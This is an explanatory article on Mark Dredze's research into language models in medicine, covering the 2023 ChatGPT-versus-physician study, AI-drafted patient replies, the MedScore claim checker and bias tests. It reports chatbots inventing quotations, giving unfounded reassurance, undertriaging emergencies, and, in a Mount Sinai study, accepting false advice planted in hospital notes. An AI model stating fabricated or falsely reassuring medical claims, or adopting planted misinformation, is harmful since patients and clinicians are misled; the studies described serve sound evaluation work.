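# Mark Dredze on the risks of using language models in medicine

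## Dredze's work and the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians

Mark Dredze is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who uses software to study what people write about their health. Outside his field, he is known mostly for a paper published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 28 April 2023. In the study, health professionals read pairs of answers to patients' questions, one by a physician and one by OpenAI's ChatGPT, and preferred ChatGPT's nearly four times out of five. Dredze said afterwards that such software could help doctors, but he warned patients not to take medical advice from it. The design of the comparison, which covered only a small part of a doctor's job, helps reconcile the two statements.

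Dredze joined the Hopkins faculty in 2009, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Computer scientist Mark Dredze named inaugural director*, and much of his early research used Twitter data. Other researchers had already matched tweets to influenza rates, but Paul and Dredze looked beyond flu in *You Are What You Tweet* (2011). They ran a statistical model over more than one and a half million health-related tweets and found mentions of over a dozen ailments, including allergies, obesity and insomnia. Baltimore Fishbowl credits Dredze's 2011 work with showing that tweets could help forecast seasonal flu across the United States.

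By 2018 he was working on health misinformation. According to the literature review *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a study he wrote with David Broniatowski and others found that automated accounts and Russian trolls both tweeted about vaccines more often than average users did. The automated accounts pushed antivaccine messages, while the trolls argued both sides, which made both sides look equally respectable and kept the debate going.

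In that work, the misleading claims came from people or from simple programs they had set up to spread them. A large language model (LLM) can produce a false claim that nobody intended. An LLM is a program that writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. During training, it processes an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen (2023) report in *We need to chat about artificial intelligence* that the first ChatGPT had 175 billion of these numbers and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, along with sample responses and feedback from people.

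The prediction step does not check sentences against the facts. The likely words are often true when the training text covers a subject well, but otherwise they can form a sentence that sounds right and is false, and its tone does not reveal the error. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Jungwirth and Haluza (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, encountered this problem when they asked GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, for public health text with scientific quotations. The text was plausible, but the model had made up most of the quotations.

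### The forum study

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) cite a 1.6-fold rise in electronic messages from patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, with each message adding 2.3 minutes of work, and a record 62% of physicians reporting at least one symptom of burnout. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could help by drafting usable replies for clinicians to check, edit and send. ChatGPT did not comply with American privacy law for medical records, so they could not give it real clinic messages. Instead they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members, where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify health professionals' credentials. Dredze had co-written a paper about the forum in 2020.

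John Ayers of the University of California San Diego led the study. Ayers and colleagues credit Dredze with design, writing and supervision. He did not rate answers or run the statistics.

The team randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each consisting of a question and the first reply from a verified physician. On 22 and 23 December 2022, they pasted each full question into a new ChatGPT session so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. The results are for GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used in its first weeks of public release.

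The team then removed phrases that revealed which answer came from ChatGPT, such as a statement that it was an AI, shuffled the two answers and labelled them 1 and 2. Three health professionals read each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. Each evaluator picked the better response and scored both on two five-point scales, one for the quality of the information and one for "empathy or bedside manner". The team averaged the three evaluators' scores and defended this method by comparing it to judging figure skating, where no correct answer exists. The comparison suits empathy better than information, because some medical questions, such as whether a swallowed object has left the stomach, do have a correct answer.

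Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's response in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, with a 95% confidence interval from 75.0% to 81.8%. The scores went the same way:

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |
| Average quality score (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Quality good or very good | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Quality less than acceptable | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy score (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
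| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The last figure for physicians amounts to nine of their 195 replies. A quarter of all 195 had 17 words or fewer.

In one of the printed examples, a person who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. In a reply of 58 words, by The Baltimore Banner's count, the physician wrote that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably passed into the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve. The physician added that many people swallow such things without trouble, but that the patient should go to an emergency room and mention the toothpick if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT's 191-word answer began by calling the worry natural and serious harm highly unlikely. It explained that wood is not poisonous but that a toothpick can stick in the throat or puncture the digestive tract, and it recommended contacting a health care provider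 about any pain, vomiting or difficulty swallowing. It added that if the patient had no symptoms, it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system.

All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer. They gave it 4.67 for quality against 3.33 for the physician's, and 4.33 against 2.00 for empathy. But ChatGPT's sentence about having no symptoms is the weakest in either reply. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of comments for journalists, that the physician's "chances are" was more accurate than the chatbot's assurance. Feeling well doesn't show where the toothpick is. The physician also covered pain that starts later, while ChatGPT's advice dealt only with symptoms the patient already had.

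In a second example, the evaluators preferred the answer with the lower quality score. Asked about a blow to the head, the physician listed the danger signs and scored 4.67 for quality, against 4.33 for ChatGPT, but all three evaluators chose ChatGPT's longer and warmer answer. The extra length was sometimes useful. When someone had bleach in an eye, the physician wrote that they would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye, and mentioned Poison Control's phone number. ChatGPT also explained how to flush the eye and for how long.

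### Limits of the comparison

The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers on a public website. Davenport observed that in the printed examples they made no attempt at empathy, knowing that anyone could read the answers, whereas ChatGPT is meant for one-to-one conversation. In their letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) made much the same point. They added that the scores might be closer if the chatbot were told to write like a Reddit user, which would have been easy to test. Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) replied to the journal's correspondents under the same title.

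Ayers and colleagues call the use of forum exchanges their main limitation and note that patients also write to clinics about refills, appointments and their own test results. In the Qualcomm Institute's announcement, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, members of the team answered that the exchanges were like those they knew from clinical practice. Their experience as clinicians gives that answer some weight, but the study included no clinic messages for comparison.

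Neither the physician nor ChatGPT had the patient's medical record. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at Bath, told the Science Media Centre that this made the comparison fair because both worked from the same text. He said it also favored ChatGPT, because its training prepares it to answer text alone, while doctors do not normally work that way. A doctor who knows the patient can take past diagnoses and current drugs into account. The study did not test whether ChatGPT could do so from a record.

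Length is harder to rule out as a reason for the preference for ChatGPT than the authors' summary suggests. They repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies, and the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% for replies above the median length and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. Davenport concluded that ChatGPT might not be preferred if the replies were equally long. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, said that without a control for length nobody could tell whether the evaluators had judged style or content. The trend supports their concern but is not conclusive. The longest quarter of physician replies started at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's ran to 168 or more, so the check did not compare replies of similar length. Physicians who write more may also take more care, which could contribute to the trend.

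The five evaluators, four physicians and a nurse practitioner, were all coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the scores. One of them, Michael Hogarth, disclosed that he advised a company that makes health care chatbots. Hiding the source of each answer should have guarded against this bias, but Davenport thought that length and style made the source obvious anyway. A later paper, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reports that a large sample of online participants with no stake in it also rated chatbot answers to forum questions as better and more empathetic, so the preference seems robust, at least for this kind of question. The same participants gave more credit for empathy when they believed that a physician had written the answer, whether or not one had.

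For judging hallucination, the study's most important gap is that no one checked the answers claim by claim. In the version first published online, Ayers and colleagues wrote that evaluators "did not assess the chatbot responses for accuracy or fabricated information". A revised version said only that evaluators did not assess accuracy "independently and specifically", though it formed part of their judgement of quality. Even so, an answer with one invented fact among ten good sentences could score well. A warm tone may also have raised quality scores. Among physicians' replies, quality and empathy scores rose together (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the study's design cannot show whether better doctors were also kinder or evaluators mistook kindness for quality. In the Qualcomm Institute announcement, Jessica Kelley, the nurse practitioner on the panel, described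 ChatGPT's messages as "nuanced and accurate", but this was her impression as a reader, and the study contains no error count to support it.

Other researchers did look for errors, using harder questions. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* describes a test on real drug-therapy queries, most of them from physicians, in which three to eight times as many ChatGPT answers as physician answers contained factually wrong information. Those queries were far more technical than a question about a swallowed toothpick, so the two results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that the 2023 ranking held for lay questions and that nobody should have applied it to medicine in general.

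Ayers and colleagues wrote that they did not know how chatbots would perform in a clinic, that they had not tested whether a chatbot's draft helps the clinician who edits it, and that people would need to review the output for false or fabricated information. They called randomised trials essential, with clinicians' burnout and job satisfaction among the outcomes to measure, and the abstract also lists patient outcomes. Hogarth repeated the call for trials in the university's announcement, although his colleague Christopher Longhurst said in the same announcement that UC San Diego Health was already starting to use such drafts.

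### Public health questions

Dredze also co-wrote a shorter study from the same group, published as a research letter in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2023. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* (Ayers, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) did not compare ChatGPT with physicians. The researchers put 23 requests for help to ChatGPT on 19 December 2022, again in fresh sessions. They took the wording from earlier tests of voice assistants, for instance "I am smoking; can you help me quit?" Two of them, each unaware of the other's ratings, judged whether ChatGPT had responded, whether the response was based on evidence, and whether it referred the person to a specific resource such as a hotline.

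ChatGPT responded to all 23 questions, and the two judges counted 21 of the responses (91%) as evidence-based. Only five (22%) named a specific resource. The two responses not judged evidence-based were to a question about a sore foot and to "I am having a heart attack; can you help me?" The heart attack response also contained no referral. The questions covered a narrower range than their number suggests, since 14 were about addiction and several differed by a single word (marijuana, pot, weed). ChatGPT still did much better than the voice assistants in the earlier test, where Alexa, Siri and three rivals together recognised 5% of the same addiction questions and made one referral.

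The low number of referrals worried Ayers and colleagues because a chatbot gives one answer, while a search engine gives a page of results, so a person may never see a hotline that the chatbot leaves out. They proposed that public health agencies compile a database of recommended resources for AI companies to use in training their models, and that lawmakers consider limiting the liability of companies that use it.

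## 2023: his advice to patients and his case for helping doctors

Dredze made only a few short comments on the two studies. In 2023 he spoke to a newspaper and a local television station, and he gave quotes for two University of California San Diego announcements and a Johns Hopkins Medicine article.

When the forum study came out, he told The Baltimore Banner that people were finding new medical uses for ChatGPT, but that this "doesn't mean the results are good", so the team had tested them. The results, he said, were "pretty good". He used the same phrase in a television interview, WMAR's *ChatGPT, M.D.?*, where he called it surprising that medical professionals preferred the software's answers. The interview probably dates from spring 2023, in the weeks after the study appeared, because WMAR called Dredze an associate professor, as the April announcement did, while the announcement of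 the June research letter called him a professor.

His case for the software began with doctors' lack of time. He told WMAR that doctors care about their patients but cannot always answer in the detail a question needs. In his example, a doctor gives the directions and the software fills in the details. He did not say who would check those details, and a doctor too busy to write them may not have time to read them closely.

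He also thought the software could help with tone. In an October 2023 article from Johns Hopkins Medicine, he said that sometimes a patient only needs to hear "I'm sorry you're going through this", which hurried physicians may forget to write but computers can easily include. He made his broadest claims in the Qualcomm Institute announcement, saying the technology could train doctors in patient-centred communication, help build new safety systems, and "eliminate health disparities" among minority patients who often seek care by message. The announcement does not explain how it would eliminate those disparities. The Baltimore Banner cited Harvard research on algorithmic bias indicating that chatbots can make inequities worse because they do not always take proper account of race, income or disability.

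In all of these uses, the software supports a doctor. Dredze wanted it to help doctors do their jobs better, and told The Baltimore Banner that "the focus should not be on replacing doctors."

### The warning to patients

"You should not go to AI systems for medical advice," Dredze told WMAR. His reasons were that patients cannot know in advance what the software will write, and that its apparent success does not enable them to tell a reliable answer from a harmful one.

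Because of the second reason, a good average is not enough. If 49 of every 50 answers are sound, it is fair to trust the software in general, but a patient has only one answer to go on, and the harmful one may be just as fluent and kind as the rest. All three professionals preferred ChatGPT's toothpick answer despite its unfounded assurance, and a worried patient would have had even less reason to question it.

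WMAR's reporter also paraphrases Dredze as saying that a visit to a doctor offers accountability that AI does not quite match. His argument depends on this point because most patients cannot check a doctor's advice either. They rely on the doctor's training and on having someone who must answer for a mistake. Chatbot companies accept much less of that responsibility. Perrone (2026) reports in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that OpenAI and Anthropic both say people should not use their programs to diagnose conditions. Doctors who disclose medical records can face fines or even prison under a federal privacy law, but that law does not cover companies that design chatbots.

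A draft reply goes to a clinician first, so if ChatGPT had written the toothpick answer as a draft, a physician could have deleted the false assurance and kept the rest. Dredze could praise the answers and still warn patients away from them because clinicians, unlike most patients, can usually judge a draft.

By June 2023, Dredze and his colleagues were also planning for people who would ask a chatbot despite his warning. In UC San Diego's *What Does ChatGPT Say When You Tell It You Were Assaulted*, he defended the group's proposed database of resources by saying that AI companies may lack the expertise to choose them. His flat warning offers little to the many people who, as coauthor Michael Hogarth said in the same announcement, turn to these assistants because "they have no one else to turn to".

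### Patients who ask anyway

By March 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures that Riddle (2026) cites in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Oxford researchers tested how well such conversations work in a 2024 experiment with 1,300 participants. Some used a chatbot to research a hypothetical medical condition, while others searched online or used their own judgement. The chatbot users identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency room. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full written scenario, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time, Perrone reports.

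The chatbots therefore had much of the knowledge, but it did not come out in the conversations. They often mixed good information with bad, and users had trouble telling them apart, as Dredze had warned. In the experiment, people also often left out facts the chatbot needed, a problem he had not mentioned in the interviews. In an example from Riddle, two users described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of the worst headache of their life, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. The other did not use those words, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay home.

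The Oxford result is weaker than it may sound. Chatbot users made no better decisions than the comparison groups, so the chatbots failed to help but were not shown to do harm. The models tested are also two years old now, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in the week before 13 January 2026, according to WBUR's *Some doctors worry OpenAI's new ChatGPT Health could harm patients* (2026), and invited users to upload their health records, which give the model more of their history. Perrone adds that it can draw on wellness apps and wearable devices, and that it still had a waiting list in early March. A record can include a prescription that the user forgot to mention, but not a symptom that began this morning, so the user still has to describe the problem well or the chatbot has to ask.

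Better descriptions might not be enough. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote the medical scenarios themselves, so the results did not depend on what a patient remembered to say. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot treated the condition as less serious than it was, Riddle reports. For example, it failed to send a hypothetical patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to the emergency department, although the patient was close to respiratory failure. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies correctly but overestimated or underestimated how long patients in more complicated cases could wait. This is a problem because success in the obvious cases gives patients confidence in the harder ones. OpenAI replied that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. Real users can add details and ask again,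 but the conversations in the Oxford experiment made the results worse.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California San Francisco, still encourages patients to use chatbots. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it," he told Perrone. Unlike Dredze, who compared the chatbot with a doctor, Wachter compares it with having no doctor to ask, which is the relevant comparison for people who cannot afford or reach one. The Oxford experiment tested this fairly directly, and people who relied on search or their own judgement did just as well as those who used chatbots. Newer models may do better, but neither the Oxford nor the Mount Sinai result shows that they do.

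Wachter and other doctors told Perrone that people with chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache should skip the chatbot and get help at once. For less urgent questions, Wachter sometimes asks both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and feels more secure when they agree. Patients can do this check themselves, but it is a weak one because two models given the same incomplete description can easily make the same mistake.

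Adam Rodman, a hospital physician and AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, sets a different limit on when patients should use chatbots. He told Riddle that people should not use them to decide whether something is an emergency, but that just before or after a doctor's appointment is a good time to consult one. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), he offered a "stoplight system" for deciding when it is safe to ask. Dredze's warning looks too broad for a patient who reads about a diagnosis and brings questions to the appointment, because the doctor is there to correct the chatbot's errors. The warning is much more convincing for a patient deciding alone whether to seek care.

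### Draft replies and doctors' time

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured whether draft replies saved time for 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. The study randomly assigned 25 of the 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately and the other 27 to get them three weeks later. The remaining 70 physicians worked without them. Christopher Longhurst, a coauthor of the forum study, also coauthored this one.

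The timings came from the health record's own logs of 10,679 replies. With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. In the group that started first, median reading time rose only from 26 seconds to 31. But Tai-Seale and colleagues had designed the study to detect a 20% time saving and did not find one.

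In one example, a patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the draft's friendly first sentence, which had the warmth Dredze expected from computers, but replaced the rest, explaining that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. One participant liked the "empathic tone" and felt better sending the messages, while others found it "overly nice".

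Other health systems had similar results. Physician's Weekly reports on a pilot by Patricia Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians used about 20% of their drafts, with no change in reading or writing time. But the 73 who answered surveys before and after reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes as long. Clinicians who liked the tool may also have been more likely to return both surveys. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise finds that clinicians in real-world pilots often felt less burdened, but used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time.

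Patients may get answers a little sooner. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports a 6.76% shorter turnaround, although the system also gave staff more to read by drafting replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, describes a retrospective study in which clinicians replied faster when they used the drafts, but adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround overall. Clinicians may choose drafts for the easier messages. Their after-hours work did not fall. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises research which found that corrections to clinical interpretations took longest per message, but scheduling corrections took more time in total because they were so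 common.

In the most critical recent account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026), Dartmouth announced that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), does not establish this. The researchers had a language model compare each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimate how much the clinician would need to add and delete. They did not time any doctors, and their hospital network did not allow them to use the drafts for live messages.

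The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its text matched their replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% less editing. The score counts deletions and additions equally, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from clinicians answering the same message differently, and a low score does not mean that a draft is wrong.

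The paper's finding that small models asked about symptoms less often than clinicians is harder to explain away. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Training the models on the kinds of content clinicians include raised their rate to 29%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

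### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

A missing question is hard to catch because the draft may contain no false sentence to correct. UC San Diego's physicians may have needed the extra seconds they spent reading to check for such omissions, so a faster review would not necessarily have been better.

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says that 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply, and that four of the drafts contained errors. The errors were false statements or potentially harmful omissions, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts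 unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal adequately with the errors. Some must have edited a draft without fixing the mistake, so an edit doesn't prove that a physician checked the draft carefully. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

This was a small simulation, and no patient was at risk. In a clinic, physicians know many of their patients and might notice more. They are also busier and would probably see errors in fewer than four of every 18 drafts, which could make them less watchful. Either way, the result weakens the strongest part of Dredze's case for draft replies, because a clinician's ability to recognise a harmful answer protects patients only if the clinician checks every draft for one.

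MDedge's *AI in Medicine* describes how Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, tried a tool that summarised patients' histories. The tool recorded slight rises in a prostate cancer marker as disease progression, although such rises are part of normal variation. Parikh caught the mistake before it entered the chart because he reviews all his notes after a visit, whether or not he has used AI. He worried about errors that "go under the hood".

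Overreliance means accepting a model's output without the checking it needs. Dredze has made no known public statement about overreliance by clinicians. His 2023 warning was about patients, not about how carefully doctors check drafts. Manisha Loss, a dermatologist who helps run medical information systems at Johns Hopkins, came closer to the subject in the Johns Hopkins Medicine article. She said that even with a better understanding of how the models produce their responses, "we still need a clinician to lay eyes on it".

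In the same article, Tinglong Dai, a Hopkins business professor, calls for doctors to tell patients when they have used AI, and suggests the wording "This was generated by ChatGPT but reviewed by a doctor." Tai-Seale and colleagues describe a similar policy at UC San Diego, where the system by default added a line stating that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message. Patients who see such a line learn that software was used, but they still have to trust that the doctor reviewed the message.

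## 2024 to 2026: checking medical answers and deciding who oversees AI

If clinicians miss errors in draft replies, software might catch some of them first. In May 2025, Dredze's group at Johns Hopkins published *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for checking medical answers. Dredze is the last of the paper's four authors, usually the senior researcher's place.

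MedScore is a form of factuality evaluation: it splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against a trusted source. FActScore, the best-known earlier system, was built to check biographies against Wikipedia. A sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" makes sense on its own, but medical advice often depends on the patient's condition or on an "if". One reply in the paper says that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the patient may need a specialist who knows them. FActScore turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two claims aren't in the reply, and the third leaves out the "if".

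Conversational language also makes answers harder to check. A checker cannot verify "I spoke with your doctor" against a textbook, or "Ice is good for this situation" without knowing the situation. Instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" are hard to match to medical references because those references mostly contain statements.

### How MedScore works

MedScore first gives a language model one sentence of the answer, along with the surrounding text, detailed instructions and eight worked examples. The model rewrites the sentence as claims that make sense on their own, keeping any conditions and leaving out sympathy and small talk.

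A second model then labels each claim true or false. It can do this without a reference, or by checking the claim against a doctor's original reply or medical texts such as PubMed articles and textbooks. For the medical texts, a search program first finds the five passages most relevant to each claim. The researchers removed Wikipedia from these texts because the search sometimes returned plots of medical films and television dramas. The final score is the share of claims labelled true.

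Huang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of answers. For AskDocsAI, they took 300 questions and doctors' replies from r/AskDocs, the forum used in the 2023 study, and had a language model rewrite the replies. The model explained difficult terms and added empathy, but was instructed not to change the doctors' recommendations. The other set, PUMA, contains 10,067 answers to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo! Answers. These are generally shorter and of lower quality than the answers in AskDocsAI.

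On AskDocsAI, MedScore extracted an average of 13.6 claims per answer, compared with 28.6 for FActScore and 3.9 for VeriScore, another earlier system. Two annotators reviewed all the claims from three answers, counting a claim as valid if it was fit to check, whether or not it was true. They judged 28 of MedScore's 39 claims valid, compared with 14 of FActScore's 75 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. FActScore produced many claims that were unfit to check, while VeriScore left out much of the advice and found nothing to check in 15% of the 300 answers. Three answers are too few to give reliable percentages, but the large differences in average claim counts fit the same pattern.

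The factuality scores themselves were less reassuring. These are the averages for claims extracted by MedScore:

| Source used to check the claims | AskDocsAI | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Own knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| The doctor's original reply | 93.4% | n/a |
| Retrieved medical texts | 63.0% | 61.3% |

The same AskDocsAI answers score 63% or 95% depending on the checker. The 93.4% measures only how closely the rewritten answers followed what the doctors had written, not whether the doctors were right. Huang and colleagues found that when claims were checked against retrieved texts, true claims mostly failed because the search had found nothing to support them, so "unsupported" often does not mean "false".

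Comparing the columns also raises doubts about the method. Advice based on replies from verified doctors scored barely higher than posts by the public when the checker used medical texts, and lower when it used GPT-4o. The questions differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two groups. Still, a hospital could not safely use such a score alone to decide which of two systems gives better advice, and the paper recommends against relying on a single score.

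### What a score of 0.9 means

Suppose a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen contains ten claims. The checker finds support for nine, so the answer scores 0.9, but the tenth gives a dangerous dose. Another ten-claim answer would also score 0.9 if the search found no support for one true, harmless claim.

The list of failed claims is more useful to a hospital than the average score, because a reviewer can use it to go straight to the dose. The score can also help a hospital compare two versions of the same tool, if the questions and the checker stay the same. Huang and colleagues say that their approach cannot measure what an answer left out. The draft with no question about whether a nauseous patient could be pregnant could therefore have scored a perfect 1.0.

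The list helps only if the checker rejects the right claims, and a follow-up by Dredze's group found that it often does not. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 540 medical questions and answers in which clinicians had marked false statements about mental health or prenatal care. With the strongest search program and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the checker, the system refuted only 17% of the errors. When the researchers also counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors, it caught 45%, but the published figures imply that only about 3% of the claims it flagged matched an error a clinician had marked. The same tools caught 81% to 97% of the false claims in SciFact, a collection of claims experts had written from research articles.

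The newer GPT-5.4 caught 26% of the errors in a smaller set of answers that five clinicians had double-checked, while the much smaller model from the original MedScore caught 35%. One difficulty is that evidence on the right topic may not match the claim. For example, when checking the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, the software may find a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. That means 300 to 600 mg for a 60 kg adult, so the claim fits, but the software has to assume a weight and calculate the dose.

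Huang and colleagues conclude that checking claims against retrieved texts has fundamental limits in this setting. That seems right when no passage settles the claim, because a better model would still lack the evidence. The conclusion is less convincing for the ibuprofen dose, which is simple arithmetic.

Some of the false alarms may also have been real errors that the clinicians missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) of the University of Southern California collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the errors, and so did GPT-5. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages. On nearly all of them, the first annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In about 70% of the comparisons, a first annotator had accepted a passage that the expert judged wrong. That figure applies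 only to disputed passages, not to chatbot answers in general. GPT-5 found many errors that people missed but missed some that they caught, so a hospital would catch more errors with both than with either alone.

### Testing for bias

In 2023 Dredze said that the technology could "eliminate health disparities". To test this, researchers need a reliable way to tell whether a chatbot treats different patients alike. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which Dredze co-wrote, shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The team generated mental health questions from simulated patients who differed in race, gender and writing style. Three language models answered, and three judged whether each answer suggested home care, a visit to a doctor, or tests and specialists.

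On average, the judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Their average kappa was 0.118, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while a common standard for human annotators is at least 0.60. Raw agreement could hide this problem. Two judges gave the same verdict on tests and specialists 98% of the time, but their kappa was zero because both nearly always answered no.

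The choice of judge could reverse a finding. One judge's assessments indicated that patients who wrote with little detail were told to see a doctor more often than patients who wrote carefully. Another judge's assessments of the same answers indicated the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues therefore advise using several judges and reporting how far they agree.

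The study found no significant differences by race or gender in the care recommended, but the judges were so unreliable that this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The judges were small models, and stronger ones might agree more. The study did not test Dredze's 2023 hope.

### False claims in hospital notes

A model can also repeat a false claim that somebody else wrote. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which did not involve Dredze, measured how often this happens. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. In one note, they added advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted it.

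Mount Sinai's announcement gives the totals as nine models and more than a million prompts. A Lancet commentary, reposted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. These are more likely to be the published figures because HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a detailed trade summary, has the same ones.

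Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. They did so even though, according to HealthManagement, the basic prompt asked them to identify false or invented medical information. They were more likely to accept a claim if the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed it.

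Tools that draft replies from a patient's record rely on the kind of text that misled the models most. Clinician review may not help much, because a doctor who compares the draft with the record will find the same false advice in both. Mount Sinai recommends checking claims against outside evidence before hospitals build AI into clinical tools. This is sensible, but the follow-up to MedScore suggests that such a check would miss many errors.

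The researchers planted a false recommendation in every hospital note they used, so the 47% is not an error rate for ordinary notes. They also did not measure harm to patients. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted false claims best. Models trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, so a medical label is not evidence that a model is safe.

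### Who examines the guardrails

By the time that study appeared, Dredze had a larger role in AI at his university. The Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025) announced him as its first director in October 2025, effective 1 November. The institute has more than 150 affiliated faculty members and plans to add 80 more. As its interim deputy director, he had already briefed congressional staffers and reporters on "the power and potential" of AI, according to Baltimore Fishbowl, which does not report what he told them about risks. In his published statement on the appointment, he focused on building and called for work to "develop fundamental methods and explore new applications".

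In June 2026 he spoke more directly about oversight, telling The Banner that "guardrails are critical," meaning limits and safeguards on AI systems. Cohn (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins already leads the medical world* that he asked who examines them and said universities have a critical role. Cohn also paraphrases him as saying that some companies are less adept at assessing the risks, which resembles his 2023 comment that AI companies may lack the expertise to choose health resources. The article is mainly about medicine, but Dredze was speaking about AI at Hopkins broadly, so his remarks are not a plan for regulating medical chatbots.

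His group's work is a fair argument for giving universities this role. The group built MedScore, then published evidence that this way of checking answers misses most of the errors clinicians marked. A company selling such a checker would have had less reason to publish that result.

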